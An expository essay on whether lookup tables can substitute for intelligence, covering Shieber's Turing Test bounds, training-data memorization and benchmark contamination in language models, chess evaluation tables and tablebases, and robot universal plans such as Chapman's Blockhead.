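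Similarly, nobody can currently prove that a giant table of conversations is the best way to simulate a human speaker, as Šekrst and Skansi (2021) point out in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, drawing on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

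## Does success on new inputs show that the whole space is covered?

Testers try a network on thousands or perhaps millions of inputs, and a table with a few million entries is easy to store. To rule out such a table, someone has to argue from good answers on the sample to good answers on a large share of the input space. Stuart Shieber makes this step carefully in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), responding to Block's example of a machine that answers from stored conversations. He argues that a conversation of less than a minute would expose the machine.

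### From the sample to the space

Shieber compares testing to throwing darts at random at a board that is part red and part black. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red very probably covers more than half of the board, but if three of four do, it could easily cover less than half.

In a test, the board stands for all possible inputs and the red region for those that the system answers properly. Shieber says that a system has a general capacity if it answers more than 50% of all inputs properly, and he sets the pass mark at 75% of the sample. Suppose a system answers exactly half of all inputs properly. On k random inputs it should make about k/2 mistakes, but to pass it can make only k/4. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of such luck to

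e^(−μδ²/2),

where μ is the expected number of mistakes and δ is the fraction by which the system has to undercut it. Here μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, so the chance of a false pass is at most e^(−k/16). Systems that answer fewer than half of all inputs properly are even less likely to pass.

| Random inputs (k) | e^(−k/16) | Chance of a false pass, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9×10^-3 | 1 in 520 |
| 300 | 7.2×10^-9 | 1 in 140 million |
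| 1,000 | 7.2×10^-28 | 1 in 1.4×10^27 |

For k = 300 inputs, Shieber gives the chance of a false pass as 1 in 10^10 and adds that a test of all humanity should produce none. His formula gives about 60 false passes among eight billion people. The error doesn't undermine his argument, because 369 inputs are enough to reach 1 in 10^10 and the bound is very loose. At k = 100, an exact calculation gives about 1 in 3.5 million.

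Other thresholds work too, as long as the pass mark is higher than the required capacity. With a required capacity of 80% and a pass mark of 85%, the bound becomes e^(−k/160), so the tester needs ten times as many inputs for the same confidence.

Someone who knew the test questions in advance could pass with a small table. Three hundred known questions need 300 entries, and if the questions become twice as long, the table at most doubles in size. But if the tester draws the questions after the table is finished, the table has to cover a fixed share of everything the tester might ask. If that share is half, the table needs 2^(n−1) entries for n-bit inputs, so every ten extra bits multiply the number of entries by 1,024. The storage a verbatim table needs to pass therefore grows exponentially with the length of the questions.

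This argument can show that a network covers a large share of the space, but not all of it. Suppose a chess network gets all 1,000 positions right in a random sample of legal positions. We can then be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of legal positions, but 0.3% is still more than 10^42 positions. If the network failed on one position in a million, a random test of this size would miss those failures 99.9% of the time.

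### How long does the test have to be?

A table that covers all inputs of n bits needs about 2^n entries, so a store of B bits cannot cover inputs much longer than log2(B) bits. Shieber calls this limit the critical Turing Test length. To convert bits into text, he uses Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character. (The figure is so low because readers can guess most letters from what comes before.)

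Shieber allows the table to fill the universe. He puts one bit in every cube with sides of 10^-35 metres, the smallest scale that physics seems to permit, which gives about 10^184 bits, and then rounds up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is 664, which he rounds to a critical length of about 670 characters. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if he had underestimated the storage by a thousand orders of magnitude, the critical length would be about 4,000 characters.

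A table that large would also be too slow, because signals from its far side could not arrive before the conversation ended. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for this delay and lowers the limit on the conversation's length from 37 seconds to 27. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit per cubic centimetre could sustain a conversation for 5.6 seconds.

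For a trillion-parameter model with a capacity of 3.6×10^12 bits, the critical length is about 42 characters, or eight words. Only the questioner's characters count, because the table needs just one reply to each question. The 42-character figure is generous because it allows only one bit per reply. At 50 bits per reply, the limit falls to about 36 characters.

So no verbatim table inside such a model can cover most of the plausible questions that are much longer than eight words. The model may still have memorized many longer texts. At one bit per character, it has room for about seven billion 500-character passages and could reproduce any of them, but they would be a negligible share of the 500-character passages that someone might type.

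Shieber uses the critical length to defend what he calls the compact conception of intelligence. On this view, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Block had considered a similar condition and objected that a conversation cannot reveal how a machine produces its answers. Shieber replies that a conversation longer than the critical length can show, with a tiny chance of error, that the machine does not rely on such storage. He claims only to have answered Block's objection, and some other argument might still show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

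But avoiding exponential storage is a weak requirement. McDermott describes a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall it. A verbatim table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, while a program that stores the name in a slot needs only one. McDermott thinks that small savings like this would barely reduce the table's size, and that anyone who shrank it enough to pass would be doing real research in artificial intelligence. He may well be right about conversation, but the compact conception doesn't distinguish a compressed table from a general procedure or a search program, since all three can be compact.

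### Which inputs count?

Shieber's bound assumes that the tester draws inputs uniformly from all possible inputs. Nobody tests language models that way, and it would be pointless to try. McDermott estimates that fewer than one in 10^621 strings of 500 characters consist mostly of common English words. A program that always replied "Sorry, I don't follow" would therefore answer practically every sampled string sensibly.

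Uniform sampling would be odd in chess too, since nearly all legal positions contain promoted pieces and most look nothing like positions from real games. Tests usually take their positions from games or puzzles, so they provide very little evidence about performance on the rest.

The same bound holds for any way of choosing inputs, uniform or not, provided that the tester draws each one independently. But the sampling method changes what a good score shows. If the tester samples from real use, a good score shows that the system handles a large share of inputs *weighted by how often they come up*. A table that stores only common inputs can therefore score well. The best table with N entries stores the N most frequent inputs, and its score is their combined frequency plus whatever it gains by guessing.

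For long texts, this helps the table less than one might expect. The entropy of a source is the average number of bits needed to encode what it produces. If a language has an entropy of H bits per character, then for large n, nearly all the n-character passages people write come from a set of about 2^(nH) "typical" passages. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, there are about 2^500, or 3×10^150, typical passages of 500 characters. McDermott's rules about vocabulary and punctuation allow 3×10^367. The entropy estimate is far smaller because it also excludes strings of common words that nobody would write.

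Typical passages are also roughly equally likely, closely enough for estimating exponents. Sampling long passages from real use is therefore similar to sampling uniformly from the typical set, which makes Shieber's assumption more reasonable than it looks. His critical length already relies on the typical set, since he counts one bit per character rather than the 6.6 bits needed to specify one chosen uniformly from 95.

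Entropy is much less informative about short inputs, or about a mixture of stock phrases and new ones. Suppose half of all questions come from a list of 1,000 and the other half are spread evenly over 10^40 possibilities. The entropy is about 72 bits, which corresponds to some 6×10^21 typical questions and doesn't match the size of either half. A table with 1,000 entries scores 50%, and adding a trillion more entries barely raises the score. A tester would have to report the results on rare questions separately to expose the table.

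Chess games are a mixture of this sort, because openings recur and later positions mostly don't. If each player had only three sensible moves at every turn, and different move orders never led to the same position, the 700 billion entries that fit in a trillion-parameter network would run out after about twelve moves by each side. Three is only a guess, but with any realistic number of sensible moves, a verbatim table could play a good opening but would have no entries for most of a forty-move game.

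Shieber also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another. A human judge breaks this assumption by following up on suspicious answers, which Shieber thinks can make the test much more reliable. A tester can also make the test less reliable by keeping to topics that the system was built to handle, which he calls a "cooked demo". The transcript then looks like a successful test but is no evidence of a general capacity. A published set of test questions can unintentionally become a cooked demo if the questions or close variants of them are in the training data.

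### How new is a new text?

The simplest way to check whether a text repeats the training data is to cut it into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and search the data for each one. The result depends heavily on n. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used runs of four, five and six, because the training data contain nearly all shorter runs and hardly any longer ones. They compared how people and OLMo-7B-Instruct, a language model with public training data, solved practical problems such as improvising with household objects.

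| Length of run | New in human solutions | New in the model's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% |
| 6 | 80% | 78% |

In a poetry task, 71% of the five-word runs in the model's lines were new, against 36% in the human lines, perhaps because some of the human lines were already online. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, studied another family of models and found that the models' text was less novel than human text for runs longer than four, and more novel for shorter ones. Larger models produced less novel text.

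Some overlap with the training data is normal even in text that a model has never seen. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) reports that 11.0% of the 13-token runs in a set of held-out text also occur in the training data, as do 1.0% of the 50-token runs. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) searched a different, smaller collection and found 2.7% of the 13-token runs from held-out human text and 0.42% of those from a standard language model's text. An overlap figure is therefore weak evidence about copying unless it is compared with the figure for human text.

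Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave commercial chatbots ordinary writing tasks and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to their answers (*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, 2024). Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word online. Human writers usually repeated less, except for some film reviewers who had plagiarized. Almost every chatbot answer shared a 30-character string with the web, but only about 2.5% shared a 100-character string.

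Shieber's logarithm helps explain that drop. Ten terabytes of text contain about 10^13 strings of any given length, and log2(10^13) is about 43. A typical 30-character phrase is therefore likely to appear somewhere by chance, but a typical 100-character phrase is not. The longer matches probably come from memory or from stock wording. Aerni and colleagues found some direct evidence of memory. When they asked for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events that the training data covered as for later ones.

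But a verbatim match doesn't prove that a model looked the text up. Morris and colleagues gave models the first half of a 64-token training sequence and checked whether they completed it exactly. Models trained on very small sets could complete every sequence. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for sequences the models had never seen. At that point the models were completing sequences because the endings were predictable. A large model couldn't store all its training text either. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which at 3.6 bits per parameter leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token.

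Counting n-grams also misses paraphrase, so Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared texts by meaning in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They used a program that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each output of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data, they looked for the closest passage in the entire training set. They then divided its similarity score by the typical score of human text that the models had not seen. A result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as unseen human text is.

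When SmolLM continued a human passage, it scored about 1, and SmolLM2 was slightly less novel. Both stayed closer to their training data when they had no passage to continue. Correct answers to school mathematics problems were also relatively close to the training data, probably because there are few ways to write out a short calculation.

An answer that is further from the training data isn't necessarily better. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one version of SmolLM2 said it is not harmful. That answer's similarity score was 4.88, which is very close to the training data. Another version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the more novel answer seems worse. Similarity scores also have no natural cut-off below which an input counts as new.

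### Test questions in the training data

Google DeepMind's chess test set shares some positions with its training set, and language benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, another open model, and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since removed the copies.

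Spiesberger and colleagues were mainly interested in "semantic duplicates", training items that differ in wording from a test item but pose the same problem or supply the idea that solves it. For example, one test item asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program for the same task. They searched all of the later-stage training data and 1% of the much larger initial set, picked out the training items closest in meaning to each test item, and had a language model judge which were duplicates. All the items in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, because most filters look for shared wording.

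They then measured how much duplicates help by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rose just as much on the half for which the model had seen no duplicates. When duplicates were as rare as they estimate them to be in real training data, about 4 in 10,000 items for each test problem, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Training on items that were only similar in topic had almost no effect.

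A verbatim table cannot explain the gain on the unseen half, because the added training data contained no entries for those problems. But as far as Spiesberger and colleagues could tell, the model had not become a better reasoner in general, since its score on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat at about 28%. That is weak evidence, because guessing gives about 24% and the stories may have been too hard for the model. Transfer was clearer in programming, where reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on a separate benchmark from 55% to 67%. What the model learned from the duplicates also applied to problems it had not seen, but how widely it applied seems to depend on the subject.

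## How can a small set of rules cover an enormous input space?

A rule can cover inputs that nobody has stored because it depends on only a few of their features. Suppose an input consists of n yes-or-no features, so there are 2^n possible inputs. A rule that fixes k of these features applies to 2^(n−k) inputs, while an entry in a verbatim table fixes all n and applies to just one.

A rule that fixes k of n binary features covers 2^(n−k) of the 2^n possible inputs, a share of 2^−k that doesn't depend on n. A rule that fixes ten features therefore applies to one input in 1,024, whether there are 20 features or 200. So 1,024 such rules can cover a space of 2^200 inputs (about 10^60) if they don't overlap. A decision tree prevents overlap by testing one feature at a time and using each result to choose the next test. If ten tests are always enough to determine the answer, the tree needs at most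 1,024 endpoints, however many features go untested. The main reply to the counting argument is that the number of rules a system needs depends on how many features matter to each answer, and may have little to do with the size of the input space.

When several rules match the same input, the system can rank them, as ELIZA and Newell and Simon's tic-tac-toe program do, or it can assign each rule a number and add up the numbers of the rules that match. A hundred overlapping rules can match in up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations. Each combination can have its own total, although the system stores only a hundred numbers.

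Rules don't work well for every function. One example is the function that returns yes when an odd number of features are present. Changing any single feature changes the answer, so a rule that leaves one feature open is wrong half the time. An exact list of such rules therefore needs a separate entry for every input, just like a verbatim table. But a program that reads the features in order and tracks whether the count so far is odd needs only a few lines.

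### Scoring any chess position with 768 numbers

Chess programmers have long used piece-square tables, which store one number for each kind of piece on each square. With 12 kinds of piece (six for each side) and 64 squares, the tables hold 768 numbers. To score a position, a program adds up the numbers for White's pieces and subtracts those for Black's. A white knight might be worth 340 points in the centre and 270 in a corner, where it has fewer moves. At 16 bits per number, the tables take up about 1.5 kilobytes, and a program can use them to score all 4.8×10^44 legal positions.

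A program can choose a move with this table by making each legal move on an imagined board and scoring the result, which is look-ahead of one move. But a move changes only a few terms of the sum, so the program can instead take the number for the piece's new square, subtract the number for its old square and add the value of anything it captures. (Castling and promotion need an extra term or two.) Only the first method represents a future position. Since both always pick the same move, an observer couldn't tell whether the program looks ahead even by knowing every move it would ever make.

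The piece-square table gives up accuracy, because a sum of separate numbers cannot express how pieces affect one another. Suppose that White is to move and has a rook on a1 or b1, while Black has an undefended queen on a8 or b8, with no pieces in between. White can take the queen if it is on the same file as the rook. But whatever numbers the table contains,

score(a1, a8) + score(b1, b8) = score(a1, b8) + score(b1, a8),

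because both sides of the equation add up the same terms. The table therefore cannot score both positions where the queen is lost above both positions where it is safe.

Storing a number for every *pair* of pieces on their squares would solve this problem and take only 294,528 numbers. A third piece standing between the rook and the queen would bring the problem back, and solving it would then take about 75 million numbers, one for each triple. That is still fewer than the Google DeepMind network's 270 million parameters, but we can't infer from the table's size how well it would play.

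### Adding with a hundred stored sums

Levesque's pamphlet for adding twenty numbers has a simpler version for adding two, which needs only the 100 sums of two digits and the carry rule. This method correctly adds all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), as well as pairs of longer numbers.

In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world where pocket calculators store addition facts that experts have typed in, for numbers from zero to one hundred. Such a calculator needs 10,201 facts, about a hundred times as many as the digit table, and it still can't answer 101 + 1.

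The digit table is little use without the carry rule. Someone who looked up each column separately and ignored carries would add two ten-digit numbers correctly only when none of the nine rightmost columns produced a carry. Each column has a 55% chance of not producing one, so this happens for 0.55^9, or about 0.5%, of random pairs.

Heuristics can get much closer. Suppose a heuristic uses only the digits in the next column to the right to predict whether a column will receive a carry. It fails only if those digits add up to exactly 9 and their column receives a carry itself, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each further column it uses cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, so with six columns it is wrong about once in two million predictions. Such a system would pass almost any test on random sums, but it would still get rare sums like 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. The carry rule never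 makes this mistake, but a system that uses it is no longer a table in the ordinary sense, because it works through the columns in order and needs the result of one to finish the next.

### Chess endings without mistakes

Chess has some exact rules that are just as short. If only the two kings are left, the game is a draw, which covers 7,224 legal positions. For most endings nobody knows a rule like this, so programmers store the results in endgame tablebases. They get exact results by working backwards from finished games, a method called retrograde analysis. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the correct moves can look artificial and counter-intuitive. In the longest known ending with seven pieces, Black holds out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture.

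In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues tested several ways to shrink a tablebase without introducing errors, using all endings with three to five pieces. They describe a five-piece position with 31 bits: six for the square of each piece and one for whose turn it is. The output is one of five results, because wins and losses that the fifty-move rule turns into draws count separately.

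One method produces rules of the kind described above, with 0, 1 or "either" for each bit. If the ranks of the board are numbered 0 to 7 in binary, a rule that fixes only the first of a king's three rank bits covers half the board for that king. The method starts with one entry per position. It merges entries that have the same result and differ in only a few bits, as long as the merged rule covers no position with a different result. It then tries changing more bits to "either", in random order, and deletes rules that the others make unnecessary.

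Another method builds a decision tree that tests one bit at a time, then merges identical branches. Around 1980, J. Ross Quinlan applied decision-tree learning to the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight, and obtained correct rules for whether a position was lost within two or three half-moves. His trees tested attributes of the position that he had chosen, whereas Gomboc and colleagues' trees test raw bits. Well-chosen attributes can make a tree much smaller, but the tree's size can then leave out some of the computation. For example, "is the knight pinned?" counts as one feature, though a program has to examine several squares to answer it.

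| Method | Size on disk (MiB) | Time per query, relative to the flat file |
|---|---|---|
| Flat file with a slot for every bit pattern | 113,121 | 1 |
| Decision tree with merged branches | 1,377 | 1.1 |
| Decision diagram (bits tested in a fixed order) | 786 | 1.2 |
| Rules with open bits | 637 | 2.8 |
| Syzygy, the standard tablebase | 378 | 13 |

The flat file makes the savings look bigger than they are. Over 90% of its slots are for bit patterns that never occur, such as those with two pieces on one square. A plain list of results for the remaining positions, at 2.3 bits for one of five results, would take at most about 6,600 MiB, so the rules with open bits are at most ten times smaller. The unused patterns help with compression because a program can fill them with whatever answer makes the structure simplest. In the five-piece decision diagrams, this cut the number of nodes by more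 than half. The compressed structure therefore also returns meaningless answers for impossible positions.

Syzygy now covers all endings with up to seven pieces. According to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it stores 423,836,835,667,331 seven-piece positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position, which is enough to play without ever spoiling a win or a draw. A tablebase can use less than one bit per position because similar positions often have the same result. Endings with six pieces against a lone king, which are mostly obvious wins, take up only 1% of the space.

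Syzygy is so small partly because it combines a table with a little search at query time. For positions where a capture is possible, it often stores a convenient value instead of the true one. The program reading it has to try the captures, look up the resulting positions, and work out the true value from those. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, finding the distance to the next capture or pawn move can also take a search one half-move deep, because the tablebase may hold that distance for only one side to move. This searching makes Syzygy the slowest to query of these perfect-play databases, though it is the most compact.

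Exact compression has saved far less than the piece-square table does. At 0.35 bits each, all legal chess positions would still need 1.7×10^44 bits. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) notes that earlier methods shrank the output of retrograde analysis only by a constant factor, and aims instead to store n positions in space proportional to the square root of n. For the seven-piece positions, that would mean about 20 million units of storage instead of 400 trillion. This goal is realistic only for structured sets, such as the positions that the first player can win within 20 half-moves, because the counting bound rules it out for arbitrary sets.

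### Are memory-saving tricks just programming?

Block and McDermott disagree about whether similar savings could make a conversation table feasible. Besides the bag of tricks, Block suggested limiting the judge to Basic English, a version of the language with 850 words. He also suggested letting his machine make human mistakes. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that has to do only as well as most people could sometimes ignore what the judge said. Block thought many such tricks might reduce the memory load without making the machine any smarter, since its whole point is to "substitute memory for intelligence".

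McDermott replied that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If any programming technique can count as a trick, then every program that converses well is a giant table plus some tricks, and Block's argument is no longer about a trivial machine. For example, the slot that stores Pradeep's name, which McDermott calls a register, is an ordinary variable. The program matches the judge's sentence against a pattern with a gap in it and stores whatever fills the gap in that slot.

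By a rough calculation, some of these tricks save little. If the judge could give any of 10,000 names, the register shrinks part of the tree by a factor of 10^4, but the whole tree has about 10^17,500 nodes. Using the trick in each of the fifty exchanges would take only 200 off the exponent. Basic English saves more, because cutting the vocabulary from 10,000 words to 850 reduces McDermott's 10^367 possible inputs per turn to roughly 10^276, but that is still far too many.

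The table shrinks much more if the machine responds only to the latest message. It then needs one entry per message instead of a tree, so the exponent falls from 17,500 to 367. If it also reacts only to keywords, a few hundred rules are enough, and the result is ELIZA. McDermott observes that the programs in chatbot contests of his time worked much like this and were ridiculously easy to expose.

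McDermott is right that Block never shows how to shrink the table and keep the conversation sensible. But his claim that doing so "would be real programming" leaves open what the program would contain. It could be a few powerful procedures or millions of shallow rules, and either would count as real programming. That description is even less informative for trained networks, because nobody writes their rules and researchers have to look inside the networks to find them.

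### Where does a table end and an algorithm begin?

Running a program on every input and storing the results turns it into a table, provided its inputs are limited in length. McDermott uses this fact to argue against Block that the giant table could be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program, produced by an automatic procedure. Šekrst and Skansi describe the same trade-off between memory and time. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 remembers that 8 × 7 is 56 and works out the rest, but she would have nothing to work out if she had memorized every product of two- and three-digit numbers. Šekrst and Skansi also point out that a lookup table can be written as a long list of if–then statements, so the way a system is written doesn't determine whether it is a lookup table.

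Compressing a lookup table can turn it into an algorithm. For example, suppose a function checks 31 features and answers yes when an odd number of them are present. A decision tree for this function has 2^31 endpoints, about two billion. But after each test, the answer depends only on the remaining features and whether the count so far is odd or even, so most branches are copies of one another. Merging the copies leaves 61 tests, one for the first feature and two for each of the other thirty. The merged diagram does the same thing as a short program that tracks whether the count is odd or even.

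There is probably no sharp line between the two extremes, but three properties help place a system between them. The first is whether it uses the same stored part several times within one answer. Every compressed table uses its entries for many different inputs, but the digit table can also use the entry for 9 + 9 in every column of a single sum. The second is whether it produces intermediate results, such as the carry, that affect later steps. The third is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

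| System | Same part used repeatedly in one answer? | Intermediate results | Steps that must wait for one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim table | No | None | One lookup |
| Piece-square table | Sometimes (two pawns can't share a square, but all pieces share the adding step) | Partial sums | Few, since the lookups can all happen at once |
| Decision tree | No | Place reached in the tree | One per test |
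| Syzygy | Yes, the capture search | Values of positions after captures | One or more per capture in a line |
| Digit table with carrying | Yes | The carry | One per column |

These properties belong to the method rather than the function. Some adding circuits work out the carries in far fewer steps than one per column, yet produce the same sums. We also can't always count a system's steps by timing it. McDermott notes that a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so his version of the table has to store a delay with every reply to seem human. A neural network normally goes through the same number of layers for each output, so its speed doesn't indicate how hard the question was.

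Levesque relies on a fourth property, whether the method extends to longer inputs. He thinks someone who had memorized all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers would not know how to add, because nothing they do suggests how to continue to eleven digits. He does count his Book C as addition, although its table is the same size, because it uses those sums inside a procedure for longer lists. This test works well for arithmetic, where it is clear what a longer problem of the same kind would be, but that is less clear for chess, because the board never gets bigger.

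### Does a compact program need concepts?

Some critics of Searle's Chinese Room concede that a giant lookup table would understand nothing, but argue that one could never exist. If a compact and efficient program passed Turing's test, they say, we would have to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning to explain how it could be so small. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports this argument and finds it extremely interesting, but is reluctant to take a position on it. The argument goes much further than Shieber's compact conception of intelligence, which makes no claim about what a compact program contains.

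The examples in this section show that the inference doesn't hold for every task. The digit table with its carry rule is small, fast and always right, and it cannot learn anything. If the carry counts as an abstract concept, then finding an abstract concept in a program shows very little. The piece-square table is a weaker counterexample because it plays badly, and the inference is about programs that perform well. The program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation is not a counterexample, because it is far too slow.

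Block imagines a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, starting from a complete description of it. The simulation needs vast storage, but the storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, since the computer solves the same equations over and over. The program contains only physics, and nothing about the topic of conversation. Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent, though he admits he only sketches the argument. A defender of the inference could answer that the concepts are in the simulated brain, which is part of the system. If that answer works, the inference survives, but we then learn little about how a program is written from the fact that the system contains concepts.

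The inference is better supported when the task requires learning. A judge could explain the rules of an invented card game and then ask which card to play. A verbatim table could handle this with a separate branch for every possible game. A compact program has no room for those branches, so something in it has to carry information from the explanation to the answer, as McDermott's register does for a name. This conclusion depends on facts about conversation as well as the program's size.

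All of this assumes that a compact program for conversation is possible. Aaronson describes how the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer can simulate human thought, could dispute that assumption. If two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious, a table of all such exchanges is finite. A computer could in principle use it to give the right replies, so Penrose cannot simply call the task impossible. He could instead conjecture that every program that passes Turing's test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, which would make the giant table essentially the best anyone can do.

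Aaronson doesn't endorse this conjecture and sees no compelling evidence for it. It would mean that no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain, even though the brain has only about 10^14 connections between its neurons. He also mentions a variant from the mathematician Gil Kalai, in which a compact program exists but finding it would take exponential resources. Language models are now evidence against both versions, because training has produced models with around a trillion parameters that hold conversations far longer than a verbatim table of their size could cover. Someone who still believes the conjecture has to claim that a longer or stricter test would distinguish these models from people, and that no compact program could ever pass it.

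## Can a size bound rule out compressed tables as well?

The counting bound shows that most functions need an enormous amount of storage, but a compressed table only has to handle one function, such as good play at chess. Ruling it out would require showing that this one task needs an enormous number of rules, however cleverly they are written. Researchers in robot planning argued in 1989 about whether counting could show this, and others later proved theorems on the question.

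### A reaction for every situation

A conventional planning program takes the present state and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. If someone interferes halfway through, the program may have to start again. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Schoppers proposed preparing reactions to all anticipated situations in advance, and called the result a "universal plan". The robot checks its sensors after every action and looks up what to do next. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. The robot doesn't need a new plan when the baby moves a block, because the old one already covers the new arrangement.

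In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that such a table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the robot's world. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, so "stop and think" is not allowed. He then counted circuits, which are made of gates that each combine two yes-or-no signals into one. There are 16 kinds of gate.

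Suppose the robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors and *a* switches that turn its actions on or off. It can meet 2^n situations and has 2^a possible responses to each, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans. To describe a circuit with g gates, we have to give the kind of each gate and name the signal that feeds each of its two inputs and each of the switches. Every signal comes from a sensor or a gate, so there are at most

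16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits. If this number is far smaller than the number of plans, almost no plan has a circuit with g gates. The table shows roughly where the two numbers are equal for a robot with one switch.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 15 billion |

One gate can feed many others, so a circuit can share parts between situations, as a merged decision diagram does. The count therefore covers compressed tables as well as verbatim ones. Ginsberg concluded that a robot can't just observe its situation and act, but has to think in between.

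Ginsberg recognized that his count applies to planning programs too, since a computer running one is also a collection of gates. He answered that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a machine could probably copy their methods as long as the world is reasonably predictable. He admitted this argument was delicate. It works only if planning problems have some structure that a small program can exploit, and a small table might exploit the same structure.

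Ginsberg expected chess to be a bad case for universal plans. A player who sees a winning combination can ignore replies that only make the win easier, but a universal plan needs an answer to every reply. The best move also often changes when a single piece moves by one square, so he saw no reason to think that a reasonable number of gates could express the plan. This sensitivity is a problem for rules that cover many neighbouring positions, but it doesn't show that the circuit must be large. Checking whether an odd number of n features are present takes only n − 1 gates, even though the result changes whenever any one feature does.

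### Blockhead and the fruitcake problem

Chapman (1989) replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Ginsberg's criticism had included Pengi, a program by Chapman and Philip Agre that plays a video game without making plans. Chapman pointed out that Ginsberg's proof is about arbitrary functions and does not depend on the inputs being sensor readings or the outputs being actions. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, because it needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels, and that the work of processing business records grows exponentially with their number.

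Vision is possible because images have structure. Many combinations of inputs never occur, and a first step that takes fairly little computation can sort the rest into categories. Chapman also pointed to Pengi's memory. Pengi keeps some information from one moment to the next, while Ginsberg's universal plan reacts only to the current sensor readings. According to Chapman, John Tsotsos had shown that vision without such memory, and without limits on the possible images, would take exponentially large circuitry, but that a little memory can make its size proportional to the number of pixels.

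Ginsberg had given a test case. Nine blocks carry the letters of "fruitcake", and the robot has to stack them so that they spell the word. There are more than 9! = 362,880 situations, which he considered too many unless the sensors supplied unusually helpful information. (If we count every way of arranging nine blocks in stacks, there are 4,596,553, and a table with a move for each would take about four megabytes. The example is better evidence of how fast the table grows than of a table that is too big.)

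Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day to solve a more general version, in which the program copies any stack it is shown. He demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10^56, configurations, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central part is a circuit of 152 gates.

The circuit has no description of the whole scene. It sees only what lies under a handful of markers, which are pointers to places in the image. For each marker, a visual system reports whether it is over a block, the table or empty space, and which letter is on the block. The circuit can tell the visual system to move a marker a fixed distance, jump it to the next object, place it on top of another marker, or find something with a given property. It copies a stack as follows:

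1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and back up by one block, and then jumps it to the right until there is nothing further. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. It reads the letter there and finds a block with the same letter to use in the copy.
3. It moves another marker to the top of the pile containing that block. If some other block is on top, it puts that block on the table and checks again.
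4. Once the wanted block is clear, it puts the block on the growing copy.
5. It moves the first marker up by one block. If the marker is over empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise the circuit repeats the process from step 2.

Almost nothing about the arrangement affects the procedure. If three blocks are on top of the one it needs, it doesn't matter which three they are or where the other blocks are.

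The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which does some of the computation. Ginsberg had complained that Nils Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by adding sensors designed for it, such as one that reports which block to move first. Chapman's "find a block labelled e" is also convenient, and he let the visual system read the program's own data on the blocks instead of analysing pixels. But most of the operations are general, and none contains the solution. Looking through 45 blocks for a letter takes at most 45 checks, so including this work would leave the total far below 10^56.

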